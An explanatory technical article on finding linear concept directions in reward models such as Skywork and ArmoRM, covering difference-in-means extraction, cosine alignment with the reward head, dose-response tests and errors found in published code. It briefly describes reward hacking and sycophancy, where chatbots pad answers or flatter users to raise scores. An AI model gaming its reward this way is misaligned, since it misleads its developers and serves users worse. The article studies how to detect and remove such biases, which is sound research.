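# Linear Concept Directions from Preference Pairs in Reward Models: Extraction, Alignment with the Reward, and the Limits of Raw Coordinates

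## Reward models, preference pairs and the residual stream

A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number for how well an answer responds to a given prompt. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that later answers score higher. The chatbot tends to pick up whatever the reward model scores highly, including traits nobody intended to reward. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward model that scores longer answers higher regardless of quality, which leads the trained chatbot to pad its answers.

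Researchers want to find such preferences inside the reward model before a chatbot acquires them. The reward model turns each answer into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the score is a linear function of that vector, so the reward rises along one fixed direction. If a property such as confidence or helpfulness also has a direction, the angle between it and the reward direction might show how strongly the model rewards that property. How much the angle shows is an open question, and depends on details of how reward models work.

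### Training on comparisons

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, hired labellers first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score from the reward model. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels are noisy, since the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

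To turn comparisons into scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows what happens if one writes each strength as p = e^r: the probability then depends only on a difference of scores. For a prompt x with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r,

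P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

The difference m is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a coin toss, a margin of 2 means a preference probability of about 0.88, and a margin of 4 means about 0.98. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(m).

A pair with a margin of 2 has a loss of about 0.13, while a pair with a margin of −2, which the model ranks the wrong way round, has a loss of about 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − 1, which is about seven times as steep for the misranked pair. Training updates therefore come mostly from pairs that the model still gets wrong or barely gets right.

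The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. The InstructGPT researchers set the zero point by adding a constant that gave the labellers' own answers an average score of 0. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tried seven alternatives to this old, simple loss on a 27-billion-parameter model. None reached a higher average on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.

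### From the residual stream to the score

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then adds to it twice: an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds the result of further computation on the vector at that position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Since every layer only adds, the final vector h in a model with L layers is a plain sum:

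h = h_embed + (attn_1 + mlp_1) + … + (attn_L + mlp_L).

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used this identity as a check on two ordinary language models. On average, the contributions of all components to a model's preference for one output over another summed to within 0.05 nats (a unit of log-probability) of the preference the model produced.

In these models, the vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's vector can therefore reflect the whole answer, and the standard implementation computes the score from it. It ignores the padding added to shorter texts in a batch and passes the vector of the last remaining token to the output layer.

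In an ordinary language model the output layer is a matrix that turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A reward model has a single vector in its place, the reward head w_r, with as many coordinates as h, and usually a constant b:

r = w_r·h + b.

The dot product w_r·h multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales h just before the head.) If one adds to h a vector that points along w_r, the reward goes up; a vector at right angles to w_r leaves the reward as it was. In a preference pair the constant cancels, which leaves

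m = w_r·(h_chosen − h_rejected).

The margin is therefore a function of the difference between the two answers' activations, so work on concept directions starts by subtracting one from the other.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, built around the vector w_r. A reward model has one output, and training has already fixed the direction used to compute it, so researchers don't have to choose which of some 50,000 possible tokens to explain, as they do with an ordinary language model. Nadaf cautions that although the last step is linear, the layers that produce h are not, so a component's contribution to the sum can differ from the change in reward caused by removing it.

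Code can also extract the wrong vector. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found this mistake in the published code of LoRe, a method for fitting reward models to individual users. The code loaded the reward model without its scoring head, then took a column of the last remaining linear layer, an internal MLP matrix, and used it as the reward direction. Nothing in the program's behaviour revealed the error.

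### Skywork and ArmoRM

Most of the published measurements on concept directions in reward models come from two open models of about 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is the simpler one. Liu and colleagues took Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replaced its final layer with a randomly initialised reward head and trained the result with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations, and Skywork distributes it as a text classifier with a single output. The first version was trained on 81,973 pairs. For v0.2, Liu and colleagues removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench and retrained on the remaining 77,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a later series that scores well above v0.2, but Nadaf used v0.2, as did Eldagla and colleagues.

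ArmoRM is the work of Wang and colleagues, who wanted a reward model whose score breaks down into parts with names. They took an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B, froze it, and fitted a linear layer that predicts 19 separate ratings from the last-token activation, among them helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They trained this layer on absolute ratings instead of pairs, on the grounds that a pair rated 1 against 5 and a pair rated 2 against 3 become indistinguishable once someone reduces both to chosen and rejected. A small gating network then takes the activation at the end of the prompt and gives 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Safety can count for a lot when the request is dangerous and for little when it is a maths problem. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues also subtracted from each rating r_i a multiple λ_i of the verbosity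 rating, just large enough to remove the correlation. With g_i(x) for the gate's weights, the score is

R = Σ g_i(x) · (r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity).

For a fixed prompt, this is still a linear function of the answer's activation. But the direction changes with the prompt, so ArmoRM has no single w_r, and Nadaf uses the average of the 19 objective vectors as a substitute.

The two models also score on very different scales. In Nadaf's tests on RewardBench pairs, the average size of the margin was between 4.5 and 9.4 on Skywork and between 0.02 and 0.10 on ArmoRM. When training ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues multiplied the score by a factor that started at 100 before applying the Bradley-Terry loss, so small raw margins were enough to reduce the loss. The models are also not independent. ArmoRM supplied the labels for 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs in Skywork's first training set, or 73 percent, while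 people labelled 17 percent and GPT-4 the rest. Much of what Skywork learned as "human preferences" therefore came from ArmoRM, so agreement between the two models about a concept is weaker evidence than agreement between two models with separate sources of labels.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that a property of text corresponds to a direction in activation space is older than reward models. Its usual name is the linear representation hypothesis, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, trace it back to work on word vectors by Mikolov and colleagues in 2013. The simplest way to find such a direction is the difference in means, which Wu and colleagues credit to Marks and Tegmark (2024). One collects activations from texts that have the property and from texts that lack it, averages each group, and subtracts:

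v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it).

Researchers usually scale v to length 1. The dot product h·v then measures how strongly a new text shows the property, so v works as a detector, or probe. They can also add a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs (h + αv), which is called steering, and see whether the output changes accordingly.

Wu and colleagues tested both uses on two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts for each layer they examined and 144 training examples per concept. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept. For steering, a written instruction in the prompt beat every activation-based method. At least in chat models, then, there is better evidence that such directions track a concept than that they are a good way to control it.

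Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same recipe to character traits. They prompted a model to answer in contrasting ways and averaged the difference in activations. The resulting directions, which they called persona vectors, could steer the model's behaviour. Nadaf applied the method to reward models, with directions for confidence, formality, agreement, verbosity, hedging and helpfulness. Because a reward model has a reward head, each direction can also be compared with that head.

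### Preference pairs and concept pairs

Difference in means needs two groups of texts, which in work on reward models come from either preference pairs or concept pairs. In a preference pair, the label marks the answer someone liked better overall. That answer may be more accurate, longer, politer and better laid out all at once, and the average difference mixes these properties in whatever proportions the dataset has. In a concept pair, someone has written two answers to differ in one named property, such as confidence, and the label marks the answer with more of it, whether or not that answer is better.

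Skywork's training data shows how much preference pairs and concept pairs can differ. For harmful prompts in the safety dataset WildGuardMix, Liu and colleagues marked the refusal as chosen and the compliant answer as rejected. For harmless prompts they did the reverse. Because refusal is chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, it partly cancels out in the average. In a set of concept pairs for refusal, the refusal would always be on the same side.

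The terms in use do not distinguish preference pairs from concept pairs. Nadaf calls the pairs used for the six concept directions "contrastive preference pairs", though their labels are properties rather than preferences. Eldagla and colleagues used both kinds on the same Skywork model. Their preference pairs came from PRISM, which holds feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and from Community Alignment, a study with 15,000 participants in five countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their 550 concept pairs, which cover eleven concepts.

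Training fits the reward head to separate chosen answers from rejected ones, so an average over preference pairs should point along the head to some degree in any reward model that works. The head was not trained on labels for confidence or formatting. If the direction for confidence also points along the head, the model may reward confidence, or the confident answers in the pairs may just have been the better ones.

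### Cosine and the random baseline

To say how closely two directions agree, researchers use the cosine of the angle between them, which is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(v, w) = v·w / (|v| |w|), where |v| = √(v·v).

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so the difference in scale between Skywork and ArmoRM doesn't affect it. A concept direction's reward alignment is its cosine with the reward head.

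Eldagla and colleagues measured the alignment of the average over preference pairs with the reward head as 0.428 on PRISM and 0.451 on Community Alignment, which correspond to angles of about 65 and 63 degrees. Such angles indicate a close relation in 4,096 dimensions, though they would indicate a loose one in two, because almost all directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to one another. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so if we draw the vector at random from d dimensions, each coordinate has an average square of 1/d. If one axis points along the reward head, the coordinate on that axis is the cosine with the head. Random cosines therefore have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for d = 4,096.

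This spread is the random-direction baseline. Eldagla and colleagues estimated it by simulating 10,000 random directions. They then compared their eleven concepts with a direction fitted to the choices of Community Alignment's participants. A cosine of 0.0353 passed their 5 percent significance test and one of 0.0315 did not, which puts the threshold close to the two standard deviations (0.031) expected from the formula. By the same measure, the alignments of 0.428 and 0.451 are 27 and 29 standard deviations from zero.

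The eleven concept directions had cosines with Skywork's reward head ranging from −0.40 for sycophancy to +0.49 for helpfulness. Even the weakest, fluency at −0.04, was more than two standard deviations from the mean for random directions, so all eleven pass the test and it does not help distinguish between them. Directions taken from real text also cluster, unlike random ones. The directions for safety and values, for example, had a cosine of 0.98 with each other. Beating the random baseline shows that a direction is more closely related to the reward than a random one would be, but it doesn't show whether the safety direction aligns with the reward because of safety or because of something it shares with nearby directions.

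## From answer pairs to a direction: capturing activations and fitting a linear readout

A concept direction can align with the reward because of the concept itself, something that tends to accompany it, or a mistake in the extraction code. The extraction is short and cheap. Eldagla and colleagues passed about 113,000 texts through Skywork for under $15 of rented GPU time, and could then fit every direction on an ordinary CPU. But several steps can reasonably be done in more than one way, and errors in them have produced striking results that later disappeared.

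### The extraction step by step

The input is a set of n answer pairs, each with a positive and a negative side. The positive answer is the chosen one in a preference pair and the one with more of the named property in a concept pair. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a hedging direction in five reward models, for example. Both sides of each pair gave the same answer to the same question, but the positive side began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The procedure then has five steps:

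1. Put the prompt and each answer into the model's chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. Use the same code for both answers.
2. Run the model on each text and store the last token's activation at a chosen layer. Call the two vectors h_i⁺ and h_i⁻.
3. Subtract within each pair: δ_i = h_i⁺ − h_i⁻.
4. Average over the pairs: δ̄ = (δ_1 + … + δ_n) / n.
5. Divide by the length: v = δ̄ / |δ̄|.

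Fein and colleagues average the positive and negative activations separately, then subtract one average from the other. If every positive answer has a negative partner, this gives the same vector as averaging the differences within pairs. Pairing is still useful because both answers in a pair share a prompt, so a topic that is common in the dataset can't appear in only the positive or only the negative answers.

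Step 5 discards the length |δ̄|, which Nadaf reports as a separability score. It is large when the differences are long and point the same way, and small when they cancel. The score is in the units of the activations, so a value from one layer or model means little next to a value from another. It also comes out too high when there are few pairs. If μ is the average difference over all possible pairs and T is the total variance of the differences, summed over coordinates, then the expected squared score is

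E|δ̄|² = |μ|² + T/n.

A property with no consistent effect (μ = 0) therefore still gets a score of about √(T/n). With 50 pairs, that is about a seventh of the length of a typical difference.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has only three activation coordinates, and three answer pairs give the differences

δ_1 = (2, 0, 1), δ_2 = (1, 1, 0), δ_3 = (3, −1, −1).

Their average is (2, 0, 0), so the separability score is 2 and the direction is v = (1, 0, 0). The sign of the dot product v·δ_i determines how v ranks a pair. The products are 2, 1 and 3, so v ranks the positive answer higher in all three pairs.

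The second and third coordinates each rise in one pair and fall in another, so both average to zero. Averaging is useful because it cancels differences that vary from pair to pair and keeps those that are consistent. However, it does not separate consistent differences in the intended property from consistent differences in other properties.

### Logistic regression on the same differences

Researchers can also fit a direction by logistic regression. They look for the vector w that minimises

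average of −log σ(w·δ_i) + (λ/2)|w|²,

where the second term penalises long vectors and λ sets its strength. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models. Logistic regression on preference pairs therefore amounts to training a new reward head while the rest of the model stays frozen.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, set this up as a classification task. They labelled each difference δ as 1 and added a negated copy, −δ, labelled 0. The copy adds no information, since its loss is the same as the original's: −log(1 − σ(−w·δ)) = −log σ(w·δ). Its only purpose is to stop the classifier from succeeding by always predicting 1.

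Leaving out the intercept, the constant that a regression normally adds to its score, has the same effect. An intercept here would be a fixed preference for whichever answer comes first. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much such a preference can reduce accuracy. Kirin trained a small neural network to compare two answers using activations from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an ordinary language model that runs its layers four times for each token. The network was right in 94.9 percent of pairs when the preferred answer came first and in 19.2 percent when it came second. Averaging its scores over both orders gave an accuracy of 64.7 percent. A linear readout with no intercept can't make this error, because swapping the answers exactly reverses the sign of its score.

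To see how the two methods are related, set the slope of the logistic loss to zero:

λw = average of (1 − σ(w·δ_i)) δ_i.

So w is also an average of the differences, but a weighted one, with more weight on pairs that w ranks wrongly or only just gets right. If λ is very large, w is close to zero, every weight is close to one half, and w points along δ̄. The difference in means is thus the limit of logistic regression under an extremely strong penalty. For a weaker penalty, as long as the scores w·δ_i stay small, we can replace σ(m) by 1/2 + m/4. Solving for w then gives

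w ∝ (C + 4λI)⁻¹ δ̄,

where C is the covariance matrix of the differences and I is the identity matrix. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and all vary equally, C is a multiple of I and the two methods give the same direction. If they are correlated, the inverse turns w away from δ̄, towards combinations of coordinates in which the variation between pairs cancels.

The three toy pairs show how far the fitted direction can turn. Their first two coordinates are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1), which sum to 2 in each pair, so a readout along (1, 1, 0) gives all three pairs the same score. As the penalty weakens, logistic regression approaches this direction, which is 45 degrees from the difference in means. The second coordinate doesn't differ on average between positive and negative answers, and it ends up with as much weight as the first only because it cancels noise in the first.

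Unlike a large logistic weight, a large positive coordinate in the difference in means shows that the positive answers have a higher average activation in that coordinate. The logistic readout may rank new pairs better, but to do so it must learn the correlations between coordinates from data, and the covariance matrix of a 4,096-dimensional activation has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With limited data, many of the correlations it learns will have arisen by chance in the training pairs.

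Eldagla and colleagues tested both methods and the model's own reward head on Skywork activations. Each figure is the share of held-out pairs in which the vector ranks the preferred answer first.

| Readout | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.591 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 0.576 | 0.649 |
| Reward head | 0.590 | 0.636 |

Logistic regression is 1.5 points less accurate than the difference in means on PRISM and 1.2 points more accurate on Community Alignment. Even if we treat the held-out pairs as independent, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points on PRISM (15,754 pairs) and 0.5 points on Community Alignment (9,010 pairs), and all the figures come from a single data split. These results don't support a general preference for either method.

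Overfitting may explain the loss on PRISM. It is certainly possible with the same activations. On Community Alignment, the LoRe method, which fits several directions and a set of weights for each user, reached 99.5 percent accuracy on its training pairs but only 61 percent on new ones. The difference in means has no penalty to tune and ranks new pairs as well as the reward head does, although its cosine with the head is only 0.43 to 0.45.

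Kirin trained the logistic readout in two ways and tested each on 8,000 held-out pairs. The readout trained on differences ranked 61.5 percent of the pairs correctly, and the one trained to label single answers as chosen or rejected ranked 60.8 percent correctly, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. Both score each answer as w·h and compare the two scores, so they differ only in how w is fitted. A small nonlinear network that also scored each answer separately reached 64.9 percent, so no single direction captures all the preference information in these activations.

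### Which token and which layer

For a reward model, the obvious token to use is the last one that isn't padding, because the reward head takes that token's vector as input. Vectors from the end of the prompt would be useless because the model hasn't processed either answer yet, so they are identical for both answers.

Code that finds the last token is easy to get wrong. Nadaf's library pads on the right, so it can find the last token's position by counting the real tokens and subtracting one. This formula fails if the padding is on the left. If a text of 100 tokens is padded to 120, its real tokens occupy positions 20 to 119, but the formula returns position 99, 20 tokens before the end. The program still runs normally and returns a plausible vector from the middle of the answer.

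Some studies of ordinary language models average over many tokens instead. Kirin averaged over up to 384 tokens, including the conversation before the answer. That conversation is the same on both sides, but it doesn't fully cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, because it makes up a smaller share of the average when the answer is longer.

Nadaf, like Fein and colleagues, takes activations from the final layer. Nadaf's measurements show why this makes sense for a comparison with the reward head. Nadaf multiplied the activations after each layer by w_r and recorded the depth at which the difference between the two answers first reached half its final value. On Skywork this happened at about 90 percent of the depth, or around the 29th of 32 layers. On ArmoRM the average was between 64 and 78 percent, depending on the kind of pair.

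A direction taken from the middle of Skywork may therefore have a low cosine with w_r even if it separates the answers well, because the later layers have not yet moved the information onto the reward direction. This means w_r is not the right vector to compare middle-layer directions with, but those layers can still be good for detecting a property. Linear readouts are often accurate before the last layer. Sinha and colleagues fitted one at every layer of three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, before and after six kinds of preference training. The most accurate layer ranged from the 11th to the 25th, with accuracies between 0.77 and 0.97.

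### Before or after the final normalisation

Even "the final layer" is ambiguous. Llama models, on which Skywork and ArmoRM are both based, normalise the residual stream after the last layer and before the output head. The operation is RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation. It divides the vector h by its typical coordinate size s(h) and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain:

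z = g ⊙ h / s(h), where s(h) = √((h_1² + … + h_d²)/d + ε).

Here g is the list of gains, ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, d is the number of coordinates, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The reward head takes z as its input, so

r = w_r·z + b = (g ⊙ w_r)·h / s(h) + b.

If the stored activations come from after the normalisation (z), w_r is the right vector for comparison, and the margin is exactly w_r·(z_chosen − z_rejected). If they come from before it (h), the right vector is u = g ⊙ w_r.

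Before the normalisation the reward is also no longer quite linear. The margin is u·(h_chosen/s_chosen − h_rejected/s_rejected), which depends only on the difference h_chosen − h_rejected if the two answers have the same s. For small changes to a single answer, we can differentiate the reward (ignoring ε) and get

slope of r = (1/s) · (u − (u·h/|h|²) h).

The bracketed term is u with its component along h removed. Making h longer without changing its direction does not affect the reward, because the normalisation divides out the extra length. Adding a concept direction that lies partly along h therefore changes the reward by an amount that u alone does not predict.

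Published descriptions don't always make clear which vector the researchers used. In the Hugging Face code for Llama, a common starting point, the last entry in the list of hidden states is z, but a hook on the last layer returns h. Kirin specifies activations from after the normalisation. Fein and colleagues describe theirs as final-layer states from before the reward head, which could mean either z or h. Nadaf stores h and compares it with the head's w_r, without including the gains. Nadaf acknowledges a small inconsistency and reports that it hardly affects the depth measurements. Leaving out the gains is also harmless for the cosines if the gains are nearly equal, but if they vary a lot, using g ⊙ w_r could change the cosines noticeably.

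Two correct comparisons can give different cosines even when the pairs, the model and all the margins are the same. Suppose the toy model has the reward head w_r = (1, 1, 0) and the gains g = (2, 1, 1), and that s = 1 for every answer. Before the normalisation, the vector to compare with the concept direction (1, 0, 0) is g ⊙ w_r = (2, 1, 0), and their cosine is 0.89. After the normalisation, the average difference becomes (4, 0, 0), so the concept direction is still (1, 0, 0), but the vector to compare it with is now w_r, and the cosine is 0.71.

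One can check whether a stored activation is z and the supposed reward vector is w_r by taking their dot product, adding b, and comparing the result with the model's score. If both are correct, the result matches the score up to rounding.

### Errors that survived in published code

The same test would have exposed the error in LoRe, whose code used a column of an internal matrix as the reward direction. LoRe therefore compared its accuracy with the wrong vector's instead of the original reward model's, and its training penalty pulled its directions towards that vector. Eldagla and colleagues corrected both problems by loading the scoring head directly.

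They also found a formatting error in the same code, with a much larger effect. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the chat template printed the rejected answers with brackets, quotation marks and commas around them. A readout could identify the chosen answer from the punctuation alone, and accuracy reached about 0.98 even on held-out pairs, because they were formatted the same way. When chosen and rejected answers were both formatted correctly, accuracy fell to about 0.59, level with the reward head. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected their published figures. Eldagla and colleagues had to discard their first set of PRISM activations because of it.

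A difference in means is just as vulnerable, because averaging fully preserves an artefact that is the same in every pair. If the brackets add (0, 0, 4) to every difference in the toy example, the differences become (2, 0, 5), (1, 1, 4) and (3, −1, 3), with an average of (2, 0, 4). The direction becomes (0.45, 0, 0.89), which mostly represents brackets, and the separability score rises from 2 to about 4.5. A very high separability score or accuracy is therefore a reason to check the formatted text before interpreting the direction.

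Train-test leakage, where information about the test pairs gets into the training data, can be harder to spot. An earlier version of Kirin's study reported that a linear probe picked the preferred answer 84.5 percent of the time. The dataset contained both δ and −δ for every pair, and the code split the data by row, so the test set included negated copies of training rows. A readout with no intercept that scores δ correctly also scores −δ correctly, even if it has learned nothing about preferences in general. When Kirin kept both rows of each pair in the same set, accuracy fell to 56.5 percent.

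That figure was too low because of a second error. The code kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, but the two sides of each pair differed only in the final reply, so the cut made 615 of the 8,000 held-out pairs identical. Another 34 had been identical from the start. Each of these 649 pairs counted as a mistake because its score was exactly zero. Keeping the end of each conversation and giving ties half credit raised accuracy to 60.6 percent with activations from all four passes through the layers, and to 61.5 percent with the last pass alone. The original 84.5 percent was also measured with the last pass alone.

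The same leak made another probe, which labelled single answers, look far worse than it was. For 74 percent of the test answers, the training set contained the partner answer, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe had learned to recognise conversations, so it tended to give a test answer its partner's label and was right only 21.75 percent of the time. The first version of the study cited this as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between answers. With the leak fixed, the probe labelled 54.9 percent of answers correctly.

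Leakage affects averages as well as regressions, because each training pair contributes to the direction that then ranks it. For pair i,

δ̄·δ_i = |δ_i|²/n + (1/n) × (sum of δ_j·δ_i over all other pairs j).

The first term is always positive. If the differences were pure noise, spread evenly over d dimensions, the first term would be about √(d/n) times the typical size of the second. For 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 pairs, the ratio is about 2, so the direction would rank around 98 percent of its own training pairs correctly even though there was nothing to learn. Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, which weakens the effect, but accuracy on the pairs used for extraction is still not evidence that a direction works.

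Sinha and colleagues also trained on signed copies, with five-fold cross-validation, but don't specify whether both copies of a pair stayed in the same fold. If the copies were split across folds, the reported accuracies of up to 0.97 have the same flaw as the original 84.5 percent.

Splitting by pair isn't always enough either. The 36 pairs from a labeller's ranking of nine answers all use the same nine texts, so splitting by pair would put most of them on both sides of the split. Eldagla and colleagues therefore held out whole conversation turns in Community Alignment. In a synthetic dataset where many simulated users judged the same answers, they held out whole prompts with all their answers. Otherwise a fitted direction could memorise which answer tends to win for a given prompt. The reward head would not have that advantage because they never retrained it.

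## The case for reading the reward from a cosine

Once the formatting, token positions and data splits are right, researchers have a direction that separates, for example, agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. The quickest way to judge whether the model rewards agreement is to measure the cosine between that direction and the reward head. Nadaf built a library around comparisons with the head, and there are good reasons to make them.

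Only the part of the activation along w_r affects the score, so the cosine compares the concept with the weights that produce the reward. A correlation between confident wording and high scores, by contrast, could come from a third property, such as accuracy. If the pairs are well made, so that the confident answers are not also the more accurate ones, the cosine should show how strongly the model rewards confidence itself.

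Developers can also make this measurement before they train a chatbot on the reward model. Training one to see whether it becomes flattering takes a lot of compute, while extracting a direction takes only one pass of the reward model per answer. On a single A100 GPU, Nadaf needed about 5 seconds per pair for an analysis based on two such passes, and about 30 minutes per pair for an experiment that replaced the output of each attention and MLP sublayer in turn.

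### Reward alignment

Since a concept direction v has length 1, its cosine with the reward head reduces to

alignment = v·w_r / |w_r|.

The three toy pairs gave v = (1, 0, 0). Suppose the toy model's reward head is now w_r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which also has length 1. The alignment is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. On this view, the model rewards the concept fairly strongly but rewards whatever lies along the second coordinate more.

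The result depends on the method used to fit the direction. With a weak penalty, logistic regression on the same pairs approached (1, 1, 0), whose alignment with this head is 0.99. Nadaf uses the difference in means throughout, so the choice of method doesn't affect the comparisons between concepts below.

### The dose-response test

The alignment is a calculation on stored vectors. To see whether the score really moves, Nadaf changes the activation while the model runs:

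1. Take the last token's activation at the chosen layer, by default the final one.
2. Add αv to it, with α set in turn to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2.
3. Let the model finish its computation, and record how much the reward has changed.
4. Fit a straight line to the change in reward as a function of α.

The slope of the line is the dose-response slope. In the toy model, the six doses change the reward by −1.2, −0.6, −0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, so the slope is 0.6. It equals the alignment here only because the toy head has length 1. The slope is measured in reward per unit of v, so unlike the alignment, it depends on the model's reward scale.

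The test is a useful check on the code. If a program had used the wrong vector as the reward head, as LoRe's code did, the slopes would not follow the alignments. The test is weaker as additional evidence about the concept, because a linear head makes slope and alignment nearly proportional for any direction.

### Six concepts on two models

Nadaf applied both measures to six concepts on Skywork and ArmoRM:

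| Concept | Skywork alignment | Skywork slope | ArmoRM alignment | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 0.074 | +0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 0.080 | +0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 0.047 | +0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 0.062 | +0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 0.080 | +0.0063 |

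Under the random-direction baseline, all six Skywork alignments are 16 to 22 standard deviations from zero. ArmoRM's smallest alignment, 0.047 for formality, is still about three standard deviations from zero.

On Skywork the dose-response curves were almost perfectly straight. Nadaf takes this as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction, and describes the reward as containing a nearly pure copy of it. "Nearly pure" is too strong. The square of the alignment gives the share of the head's squared length that lies along the concept, and for agreement this is 12 percent. The squares for all six concepts add up to 51 percent, but the concepts probably overlap, so their combined share is likely to be smaller. (The directions Nadaf extracted for four broader qualities had cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 with one another on Skywork.)

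Nadaf tested whether Skywork, which rewards agreement, also rewards flattery. In each test pair, one answer corrected a user's false claim and the other agreed with it flatteringly. Skywork scored the flattering answers lower, by 5.82 standard deviations of the score differences, though there were only two pairs. Nadaf concludes that Skywork rewards substantive agreement, which tends to go with being correct, and penalises flattering agreement.

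Other entries in the table are harder to explain. Hedging and confidence are nearly opposites, so a model that rewards one should penalise the other, but both have positive alignments on both models. Nadaf also tested directly whether Skywork rewards confidence and length, which is what the cosines are supposed to show, and the results disagreed with the cosines. When two answers had the same content, Skywork on average scored the authoritative version below the hedged one, although confidence has an alignment of +0.261. It also scored answers padded to three or four times their length below the short originals, although verbosity has an alignment of +0.323. These tests used only two pairs for confidence and three for length, too few to show that the cosines are wrong.

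### Flagging concepts and editing the head

Nadaf wants to use the alignments to predict reward hacking, in which a chatbot raises its score in ways the developers did not intend. The library flags a concept as a hacking risk if it aligns well with the head and is already known to be exploitable. On Skywork, verbosity is an obvious candidate, since padding an answer is easy. Nadaf also suggests running the library's diagnostics at intervals while a reward model is training, and raising an alarm if the model starts to reward a bias it used to penalise.

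A flagged concept could then be removed from the head. The simplest edit subtracts the head's component along v:

w_r′ = w_r − (w_r·v) v.

In the toy model this turns (0.6, 0.8, 0) into (0, 0.8, 0), and the concept no longer affects the score. But it also changes the margins on the three pairs from 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0 to 0, 0.8 and −0.8, so one pair is now tied and another is in the wrong order. On Skywork, removing agreement would leave the head with 94 percent of its length, but the remaining length is a poor guide to how many pairs it would still rank correctly. Nadaf also mentions retraining only the head, which might recover some of the lost accuracy.

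Nadaf has not tried any of these edits, and says the open question is whether a chatbot trained on the edited model would stop exploiting the concept. Before that, someone has to choose which concepts to remove, and the alignment isn't enough to decide this. Nadaf proposes agreement as a candidate for removal, but elsewhere interprets it as substantive agreement that the model is right to reward. The alignment is 0.340 under either interpretation.

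Editing may be easier in a model designed for it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents a reward model that converts its activations into sparse features. Only a few features are active for any given text, and each is meant to have a single meaning. The head computes the score from these features, so developers can see which ones raised it and adjust their influence.

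Researchers could test whether alignments predict hacking. For a different measure in the library, Nadaf outlines an experiment in which researchers leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the measure to predict which quality will suffer, and then train a chatbot to see whether it does. A similar experiment for the cosines could rank concepts by alignment and check whether the top ones increase most in the trained chatbot's answers.

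### Why ArmoRM's low alignments do not mean weak rewards

ArmoRM's alignments reach only 0.080, and Nadaf concludes that the model's reward does not align cleanly with any single concept direction. The table can't support this conclusion, because the alignments are cosines with a vector that ArmoRM does not use to score answers.

ArmoRM combines its 19 ratings with coefficients c_i that depend on the prompt x. If w_i is the weight vector for rating i, the reward direction for that prompt is

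w(x) = c_1(x) w_1 + … + c_19(x) w_19.

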